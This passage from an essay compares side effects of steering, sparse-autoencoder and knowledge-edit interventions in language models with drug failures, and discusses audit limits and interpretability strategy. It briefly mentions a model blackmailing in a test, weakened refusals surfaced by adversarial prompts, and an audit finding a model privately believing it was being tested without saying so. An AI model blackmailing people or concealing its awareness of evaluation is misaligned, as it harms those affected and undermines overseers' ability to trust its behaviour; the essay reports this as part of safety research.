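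No similarity score can correctly predict both effects in such a pair, because similarity scores are symmetric. If A raises B by 0.3 and B lowers A by 0.3, a score f with f(A, B) = f(B, A) gives the same prediction for both effects, so at least one prediction must have the wrong sign. This applies to cosine, adjusted versions of it, and any other similarity measure.

Asymmetry explains only part of cosine similarity's failure. When the two effects in a pair have opposite signs, a symmetric score has to be wrong about only one of them. It could therefore still get the sign right for 87 to 91 per cent of the effects in pairs where both effects are significant, and explain a good part of the variation in effect size. When Ong and colleagues tested plain cosine similarity on behaviours left out of the fit, it explained 6, 1 and 19 per cent of the variance in the three models. They also tested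 several adjusted versions. The best one differed between models and explained at most 23 per cent, and a developer would need the measured matrix to know which one to use.

A low cosine between a new steering vector and the model's refusal direction is not evidence that steering will leave refusals unchanged, although a common safety check treats it that way. Across the vectors in the study, this cosine correlated slightly negatively with the measured effect on refusal (between −0.22 and −0.11), and the 95 per cent intervals excluded positive correlations above 0.19.

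### Forecasting side effects from unsteered text

Ong and colleagues then tried to predict the matrix without steering. Their forecast separates the direction that changes a behaviour from the direction that reveals it:

1. Collect between 1,288 and 2,039 ordinary answers from the model, with the judge's scores and the activations at two layers. One is the layer where steering would take place, and the other is four to five layers later.
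2. Fit a linear map W that predicts the later activation from the earlier one.
3. For each behaviour j, fit a linear probe rⱼ that predicts the judge's score from the later activation.
4. To forecast the effect of steering behaviour i on behaviour j, carry the steering vector vᵢ forward with the map and take its dot product with the probe:

forecast = (Wvᵢ)·rⱼ

Suppose the map leaves directions unchanged. Behaviour A has the steering vector (1, 0) and the probe (1, 0.5), and behaviour B has the steering vector (0.6, 0.8) and the probe (−0.5, 1). The cosine between the steering vectors is 0.6, which suggests that each behaviour raises the other. However, steering A is forecast to change B by 1 × (−0.5) + 0 × 1 = −0.5, while steering B is forecast to change A by 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.0. Using separate directions for steering and reading therefore allows the two effects to have opposite signs,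 which no similarity score can produce.

The researchers tested the forecast on steering vectors whose measured effects they had held out. The table gives the average rank correlation between predicted and measured side effects, for target behaviours with reliable probes.

| Method | What it requires | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cosine | Steering vectors | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
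| Probe without the map | Unsteered text | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Map and probe | Unsteered text | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Probe on the real shift | Steering the model | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Average effect on each behaviour | The measured matrix | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Effects of the most similar vector | The measured matrix | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Limit set by measurement noise | | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

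The forecast clearly beats plain cosine but is far from the limit set by noise. Replacing the predicted shift in activations with the actual shift helped little, except in the larger Gemma model, so most of the remaining error seems to come from the probes. The results also depend on leaving out behaviours that the probes detect poorly. With all 67 behaviours included, the correlations fall to between 0.22 and 0.30.

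The forecast is best known for predicting the direction of side effects. Among the tenth of predictions with the largest predicted size, it got the direction right in 68, 78 and 71 per cent of cases, compared with 50 to 58 per cent for always guessing the more common direction. But plain cosine scored 66, 75 and 67 per cent on its own largest predictions, and the difference could be chance. The forecast's clearer advantages are that it better ranks a vector's whole set of side effects and that it covers behaviours that have no working steering vector.

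The forecast is worse at finding the largest effects. A developer may be able to check only five behaviours for each new vector. Of the five that the forecast ranked highest, between 25 and 34 per cent were among the largest tenth of effects in the matrix. Ranking behaviours by how much they had moved on average under other vectors raised this to between 42 and 54 per cent. Some behaviours evidently change easily under any intervention and belong on every developer's list. Finding them requires at least one measured matrix, but the averages can then be reused on the same model without further measurement.

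Measuring a single vector directly takes 96 × 20 = 1,920 answers, about as many as the forecast needs for its training data. The forecast therefore saves work only when a developer has several candidate vectors to compare. For one vector about to go into use, direct measurement takes about as much work and is much more accurate.

### Predicting which SAE features will be disturbed

An audit can also measure changes inside the model, which does not require a judge. In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) took 300 dictionary entries from each of four models and steered with each one at a strength of 1. Duan then used a second sparse autoencoder, at a later layer, to count how many other features had shifted by more than 0.05. Duan tried to predict this number from properties measurable without steering, such as how crowded an entry's surroundings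 are, how often it is active together with others, and how strongly its direction affects the model's next-word scores.

Duan also tested whether the predictions help choose features. After training on some of the entries, the method ranked the rest from cleanest to messiest. The last column of the table shows how many fewer features the cleaner group disturbed on new text, relative to the size of its effect on the output.

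| Model | Rank correlation with the number disturbed | Reduction in the cleaner group |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.56 | 13% |
| Pythia-70M | 0.61 | 4% (could be chance) |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.38 | 4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.63 | 26% |

In GPT-2, the best single predictor of the number disturbed was crowding, with a correlation of 0.47. In Pythia and Llama, it was the effect on next-word scores. This partly answers a question Khan and colleagues left open about crowded features. At equal strength, steering them disturbs more of the network, at least in GPT-2. Crowded features need a smaller push, but the screening result suggests that this does not fully cancel the extra disturbance, although it does not separate crowding from other geometric properties.

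The benefit of screening is less stable than the correlations. When Duan repeated the Llama experiment with a dictionary four times as large, prediction still worked, but the cleaner group no longer disturbed reliably fewer features. Instead, its effects on the output were more consistent across contexts. A developer who changes dictionaries would have to validate the screen again.

The count also treats all disturbed features alike, so a shift in a feature for punctuation counts as much as one in a feature for deception. It includes only later features that are often active, so it misses rare ones that might matter most. A steering strength of 1 is weak, and stronger steering could move features past thresholds that these tests did not reach.

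### Predicting the ripple effects of an edit

For knowledge edits, a simple similarity score appears to work much better. Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLARE-ty Amid Chaos*, run the unedited model on two facts and record the activation at the last token of each subject's name. They take it from the last of the layers thought to store facts, about a third of the way through the model. The score, called CLaRE, is the cosine between the two activations:

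CLaRE(i, j) = hᵢ·hⱼ / (‖hᵢ‖ ‖hⱼ‖)

They then edited one fact in each of 1,000 pairs and measured how much the model's output scores changed for the other fact. Across three models and five editing methods, CLaRE's scores had a rank correlation of 0.80 to 0.92 with this change. An earlier method, which compares how training on each fact would change all the model's weights, reached 0.39 to 0.69. CLaRE is also nearly three times as fast and stores only one short vector per fact, so the researchers could compare 11,427 facts with one another. An edit's effect on the other fact grew sharply above a CLaRE score of roughly 0.7. In GPT-J, the fact that Kate Winslet is a UK citizen scored above 0.7 with 1,257 other facts.

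This problem is easier than forecasting the effects of steering, for several reasons. CLaRE predicts only the size of a change, so opposite signs do not matter. The editing methods tested also belong to one family, and in ROME's formula the unwanted shift under another key depends on that key's weighted overlap with the edited key. The similarity between two subjects' activations plausibly approximates that overlap well. These results therefore do not conflict with the finding that cosine similarity predicts steering effects poorly, and they may not extend to edits made by fine-tuning.

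The correlations are probably higher than a developer would see in practice, because Baser and colleagues selected pairs to cover a broad range of effect sizes. Most pairs of facts in the collection have scores between 0.2 and 0.6, where effects are small and hard to rank. The figures for Llama 3 are also inconsistent. The main comparison gives 0.80 to 0.88, but an analysis of individual layers, described as using the same pairs, gives 0.62 to 0.71 for the same score.

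A high score suggests a collateral effect but does not guarantee one. After an edit to GPT-2 XL that changed Denmark's capital to London, the log-probability of Stockholm as Sweden's capital changed by only 0.07, despite a score of 0.88. Other effects that the paper lists as minimal are larger. One answer's log-probability changed by 2.12, which is a factor of about eight in probability if the logarithms are natural.

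CLaRE also cannot distinguish wanted ripple effects from unwanted ones, so a fact with a high score may be one that should change. The score is most useful for choosing which facts to test after an edit, or which to protect during one, as AlphaEdit does. Baser and colleagues did not test whether protecting high-scoring facts reduces the damage.

### What an audit can establish

A side effect that persists when the measurement is repeated and holds up in a comparison with random directions is good evidence of a real problem. Finding no side effect is weaker evidence that none exists, because it depends on how small an effect the audit could have detected. In the cross-effect matrix, the smallest detectable change was typically 0.10 to 0.12 points on a scale from 1 to 4. Ong and colleagues treat entries that fail the significance test as zero, so they would usually miss a true effect of 0.05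 points.

Rare failures are especially easy to miss. Suppose steering causes 1 per cent of answers to jump from 1 to 4 on a measure of dangerous advice. The average rises by only 0.03, well below the detectable change of 0.10. About one answer in 30 would have to jump for the average to rise that much. Reading individual answers helps, but if a failure occurs once in 10,000 answers, an audit of 1,920 answers has at most about a 17 per cent chance of containing even one. Developers who worry about such failures need prompts designed to provoke them. Goyal and Daumé used such prompts to find weakened refusals after ordinary tests had shown almost nothing.

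Testing many behaviours, by contrast, can produce false positives. Each Gemma matrix has 3,432 entries to test, so at the usual 5 per cent threshold about 172 would look significant even if steering had no side effects. The researchers used a correction that aims to keep false positives to about 5 per cent of the significant results, or roughly 56 of the 1,124 in the smaller Gemma model. This is enough to support the claim that side effects are common, but any particular entry could still be a false positive, so a developer who plans to act on one should repeat the measurement with new prompts.

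The judge is another weak point. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.93 with those of a second model from a different family. But when one of the researchers rated 20 answers for each of 15 behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, only four behaviours reached the planned correlation of 0.70: harmful intent, empathy, analogies and simple explanations for beginners. The lowest correlation was 0.30. Twenty answers give a rough estimate, and the human ratings started from a language model's drafts, but the result could mean that the two judges make the same mistakes. For the other 11 behaviours, the matrix reliably shows what changes the judge's score, but a person might not notice the same changes.

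Testing a list of behaviours also misses changes in behaviours that aren't on the list. Measuring internal features avoids having to name behaviours in advance, but researchers then have to work out which of the changed features matter. Internal measurements could suggest behaviours to add to the list.

These limits also matter when reading a developer's own report of a steering experiment, such as one in a system card, the document that describes a model's capabilities and safety tests. Suppose steering towards calm reduces blackmail in a test from 20 per cent of runs to 5 per cent. Even if random directions of the same size have no such effect, the model may be blackmailing less because it has become worse at planning or at understanding the emails. A reader therefore needs results for unrelated abilities as well as for random directions, and the number of runs, to judge how large an effect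 the tests could have missed.

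## Do model interventions and drugs fail for the same reasons?

The comparison between drugs and model interventions rests on an argument with four steps:

1. Drugs aimed at one target often fail because of how the parts of a cell are connected.
2. The parts of a language model are connected in a similar way.
3. Interventions on one part of a model fail in the ways that such connections would produce.
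4. Remedies that work for drugs should therefore work for models.

Network pharmacologists argue, in works such as *Network pharmacology*, that drugs often fail because their targets are connected to other parts of a biological network. But some drugs fail for reasons that have little to do with these connections.

The second step is only loosely true. The map of *E. coli* that Ágoston and colleagues attacked has little more than one link per node, each joining a particular regulator to something it controls. In a transformer, every later block reads the same residual stream, so almost any component could affect almost any later one. Training narrows down which connections matter. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 4 per cent of the connections carried most of a steering effect.

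The third step needs a definition of "the same reason", because failures that look alike can have different causes and need different remedies. A drug and a model intervention fail for the same reason if the same causal structure produces both failures and the same kind of remedy works on both.

### The five reasons compared

| Why the drug fails | Does it depend on the cell's connections? | Match with models |
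|---|---|---|
| The target does not drive the disease | No | Close |
| The drug binds other molecules | No | Partial |
| The target has other jobs | Yes | Close |
| The effective dose is near the harmful one | Partly | Partial |
| The cell restores what the drug suppressed | Yes | Close for backups, none for feedback |

The drug dalcetrapib raised HDL cholesterol, but raising HDL turned out to be a poor way to prevent heart attacks. Researchers make the same mistake when they target something they can detect in a model but the model does not use. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026), an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, revisits a well-known example in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network. A car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons, and researchers supposed that later neurons read the combination to recover the car, but Cammarata now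 reports that nothing reads it.

Both fields also share a remedy, which is to test whether changing the target changes the outcome. Drug developers look for genetic evidence that a target matters, and Ong and colleagues kept only the steering vectors that changed the behaviour they were meant to change. The target need not be the natural cause in either field. Knowledge edits often succeed at layers where tracing does not find the fact, and aspirin lowers a fever whatever infection caused it. This close match does not support the network argument, because people can mistake a sign for a cause in any system.

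Whether a drug binds to unintended molecules depends mostly on shape. Terfenadine blocked the potassium channel hERG because it fitted the channel, regardless of any link between hERG and the drug's intended target, the histamine receptor. Similarly, a steering vector affects unintended features whose directions are similar to its own. More selective targeting sometimes helps, as it does with drugs. For example, Park and colleagues protected many more neighbouring facts by removing the parts of an edited key that many subjects share.

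However, a chemist can often redesign a molecule so that it no longer fits hERG, whereas if a model stores more features than it has dimensions, every vector must overlap with some other feature. If Cammarata is right that networks don't pack unrelated features together like this, this difference from drugs largely disappears. The steering vectors researchers use would still overlap, whatever the cause, so I would still call the match partial.

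Model interventions and drugs fail in more similar ways when the target has other functions. EGFR inhibitors cause rashes because skin cells also need EGFR, and a model that re-checks its work less also catches fewer errors. However, few experiments have traced such a side effect to the components responsible, and in the personality studies the judge's scoring could explain part of it. The stronger evidence is that accuracy fell under several quite different methods of suppressing re-checking, much as a rash recurs across EGFR inhibitors. An EGFR inhibitor that acted only in the tumour would spare the skin. Similarly, steering a model only on relevant inputs has reduced toxic output more than steering it on every input, within the same limits on side effects. Neither approach helps when the wanted and unwanted uses of the target occur in the same tissue or on the same inputs.

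The parallel between drugs and model interventions is looser for dose. Shi and colleagues describe a comparison by Wu and colleagues (2025) in which stronger steering reduced instruction following for every method tested. As steering strength increased, the target concept kept growing stronger at later layers but rose and then fell at earlier ones. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) similarly found that steering often shifted the target behaviour reliably, while other capabilities were much more fragile. This pattern resembles vemurafenib's narrow range of usable doses.

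The harm may arise differently, though. A drug can occupy each copy of its target only once, so beyond some dose extra drug adds mainly side effects, whereas an added vector has no such limit. Part of the disturbance from a vector also has little to do with its target. In experiments by Gupta and Gupta, random directions changed the model's next-word predictions 54 to 60 per cent as much as the chosen direction at the same strength, measured by KL divergence. Rotating the activation instead of adding a vector, as Nguyen and colleagues did, is one effective remedy, but it has no obvious counterpart in medicine.

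Gupta and Gupta's own result is the best counterexample to the idea that model interventions have a narrow window between helping and harming, since one strength helped some inputs and harmed none. But some drugs also have wide windows, so this one result does not show that model interventions differ from drugs in this respect.

The last reason covers both backups and feedback. The backups that Csermely and colleagues described in cells have a close counterpart in GPT-2's backup heads. The remedy in both cases is to target the main component and its backup together, which has a larger effect than the sum of targeting each alone. Vemurafenib instead fails through feedback, which is impossible within a single forward pass of a transformer.

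Saadatinia and colleagues propose that well-aligned pushes at successive layers stop later layers from compensating. When they dropped or reversed the alignment requirement, the text broke down on the hardest behaviours. This is evidence that the pushes need to be coordinated, but pushes that interfere with each other could cause the same breakdown even if later layers don't compensate.

### Ablating a microprocessor

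Do similar results from ablating cells and models show that similar mechanisms are at work? *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) provides a useful test, because it describes removing parts from a system that engineers fully understand. Jonas and Kording simulated the 3,510-transistor processor from an Atari games console and disabled each transistor in turn to see whether the machine could still start each of three games.

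Disabling 1,565 of the transistors had no effect on any game, and disabling another 1,560 stopped all three. The other 385 stopped one or two games. The transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, and if removing one stops only Donkey Kong, that game needs an operation that the other two don't. A researcher who knew nothing else about the chip might wrongly conclude that it contains a "Donkey Kong transistor".

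This weakens the third step of the argument. The chip did not evolve or learn, and it cannot adapt as a tumour does, yet many single hits do nothing and others do far more than expected. This pattern is therefore poor evidence that two systems share a mechanism. Similarly, ROME's sudden collapses looked like the fragility of a connected system until researchers found inconsistent keys in the code.

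The study also shows that an intervention can control behaviour without explaining it. Removing that transistor stops Donkey Kong and keeps the other two games working, even though the transistor's name is misleading. But Jonas and Kording expect such findings to generalise poorly to other games, so the intervention looks specific only because they tested three games. A steering vector that passes a few ability tests may look specific for the same reason.

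Jonas and Kording suggest that ablations would be more informative if the chip could repeat a single operation. Language models partly allow this, since a researcher can write thousands of prompts that need the same operation, as in the work on GPT-2's name movers. A transistor is also arguably too small a unit, more like a single weight than a feature. Jonas and Kording accept that removing a whole graphics chip might roughly separate functions, but they do not count knowing where a function is located as understanding it.

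### Where models differ from cells

A researcher can read every activation in an open model, run the same prompt with and without an intervention, and then remove the intervention. A patient cannot both take a drug and not take it, so drug trials need control groups. However, full access to a model does not guarantee that researchers will understand it. Jonas and Kording had the chip's complete wiring diagram and about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second of simulation, but standard neuroscience methods still did not reveal how the processor organises its work. Removing a steering vector also does not undo actions the model took while it was applied, such as deleting a file.

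A model's weights do not change between answers, so a steering vector that works on a set of prompts today will work on them next month. A tumour that shrinks at first, by contrast, may grow back from a few resistant cells. But if a developer trained the model with the vector in place, and the vector made it worse at the training task, training would favour weight changes that counteract the vector. This would resemble acquired resistance, although it would come from adjusting one set of weights rather than from the survival of resistant cells.

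A model feature also depends partly on the method used to find it, whereas a drug target such as EGFR exists whatever biologists believe about it. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out that sparse autoencoders, and even causal analyses, can yield plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Their title refers to a study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. They recommend treating each explanation as a statistical estimate and testing it against explicit alternatives.

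Whether a side effect counts as off-target can depend on which feature is chosen as the target. InceptionV1 has a neuron that responds to both cats and cars. Cammarata argues that it detects a V shape common to both. If a researcher strengthens the neuron to make the network detect cars and it also detects cats, the effect is off-target if the target is "car" but on-target if the target is "V shape". Drugs have this problem too, as the skin cancers caused by vemurafenib showed.

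Testing costs much less for models than for drugs, which made a cross-effect matrix like that of Ong and colleagues possible. Csermely and colleagues advised drug developers to test candidates in whole living systems instead of relying on predictions, and model developers can do the equivalent at little cost. But they have to repeat the tests for each new model because each has its own directions, whereas EGFR is nearly the same protein in every patient. *How Far Can You Steer?* found that the useful layers formed narrow bands whose locations differed between models. The paper also warns that an intervention that preserves one set of abilities may still damage others, and that control over multiple-choice answers may not extend to free text.

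### Should researchers aim for a complete mechanism?

In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that models are so complex that a full account of their mechanisms is a poor goal. They describe models as complex systems, with countless weak, nonlinear connections between huge numbers of components. They point out that meteorologists do not forecast the weather by tracking molecules, and think researchers should not expect to explain a model neuron by neuron either. A model's weights can take up terabytes, so an explanation short enough for a person to grasp would have to leave out rare cases, which are often where the risks lie. Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue that years of work on neurons, circuits and sparse autoencoders have produced almost nothing of practical use.

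Their alternative is to work from the top down with representation engineering, which reads and changes patterns of activity across many neurons. Ong and colleagues' results give this some support. Across the 67 behaviours they measured, the side effects of steering had fewer than five effective dimensions, compared with 23 to 26 in shuffled data, so there are simple regularities at the level of behaviour. But steering is a form of representation engineering, and these regularities are in its side effects, so working at a higher level does not avoid the problem. The argument from compression is also weaker than it seems, because a developer who wants to change one behaviour needs to know only what it shares with others, not everything the model does.

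In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kästner and Crook start from a similar comparison with biology but reach the opposite conclusion. Biologists understand organisms by breaking functions down, locating them and experimenting on the parts, and they think complex AI systems call for the same methods. One of their examples is CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, which identified an apple as a phone when the apple had a label reading "phone" stuck on it. Ordinary tests had given no reason to expect this error. It made sense once researchers found neurons that respond to both images and written words, so mechanisms can be useful even when a system is complex.

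Others expect better decomposition to make precise intervention possible. Cammarata goes furthest, arguing that researchers do not need to untangle networks because most neurons are already understandable. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, which considered strong positive and negative activations separately, roughly 90 per cent of neurons had one main function and about 7 per cent had two related ones. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) silenced the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations in the expert blocks of a related Qwen model, separately for each pass through the model. This raised the model's loss by only 2.9 per cent.

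Reactions to Cammarata's essay have been mixed. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Chris Potts of Stanford considered it little more than a hunch, while Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said people understand less than 0.01 per cent of how leading models work. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the silencing test on 23 models with the same limit on loss. The share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number needed grew about twentyfold. Larger models may therefore be both sparser and harder to follow.

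A neuron with one clear job can still feed several later components, just as one receptor serves both tumour and skin. Giving every unit one clear job should therefore reduce an intervention's off-target effects but leave many of its on-target side effects in place.

A more practical approach is to judge tools by whether they help with a particular problem. Google DeepMind's interpretability team adopted this approach in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), moving away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar shift at Anthropic, where the team had aimed to decompose models into understandable components and explain how these interact. The team now gives more weight to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring models and finding out why they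 misbehave. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

An example is the natural language autoencoder, a pair of networks that translates activations into text and back, like the pair Vitenko used to find a direction for concise reasoning. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, used one to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. It revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. The researchers checked these findings with other methods, which matters because the autoencoder's training rewards accurate reconstruction of the activations and does not directly reward truthful descriptions.

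Reading a model's activations does not change its behaviour, so monitoring and diagnosis have no collateral effects. Acting on a diagnosis by steering, editing or retraining the model can cause them. It is reasonable to judge such an intervention by its results, but tests can miss side effects. Goyal and Daumé used adversarial requests to find weakened refusals that ordinary tests had missed.

### A prediction that could fail

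Interpretability researchers discovered polysemantic neurons and backup heads without help from pharmacology, so these barely count as predictions of the analogy with drugs. Predicting a result that nobody yet knows would be a better test. Ágoston and colleagues suggested trying multiple weak hits on other kinds of network, and one could compare several weak interventions on a model with one strong one. But simple geometry already gives a reason to expect less disruption when a change is spread over several directions, so we would learn little about cells if the weak interventions disrupted the model less.

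The combination of BRAF and EGFR inhibitors suggests more specifically that intervening on a second component should help most when it compensates for the first. Suppose a backup makes up half of whatever the main component loses. To lower a behaviour by 2, a researcher could remove 4 from the main component alone, or remove 2 from it and cancel the backup's rise of 1. If disruption grows with the square of each change, the first option causes 16 units of disruption and the second causes 4 + 1 = 5. Without compensation, removing 2 from one component causes 4 units, and removing 1 from each of two components causes 2. Intervening on the second component therefore reduces disruption by a factor of 3.2 with compensation and 2 without it.

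GPT-2 would be a good place to start, because researchers already know its name-mover heads and their backups. They could lower the model's preference for the right name by a fixed amount, either by acting on the name movers alone or by acting on the backups too, and compare the damage on ordinary text. They would then repeat the comparison for behaviours without known backups. The analogy with drugs predicts that adding a second target helps more where components compensate for each other. This prediction could easily fail, because the backup heads sometimes move names in ordinary text too, and suppressing them may do more harm than suppressing the name movers more strongly.
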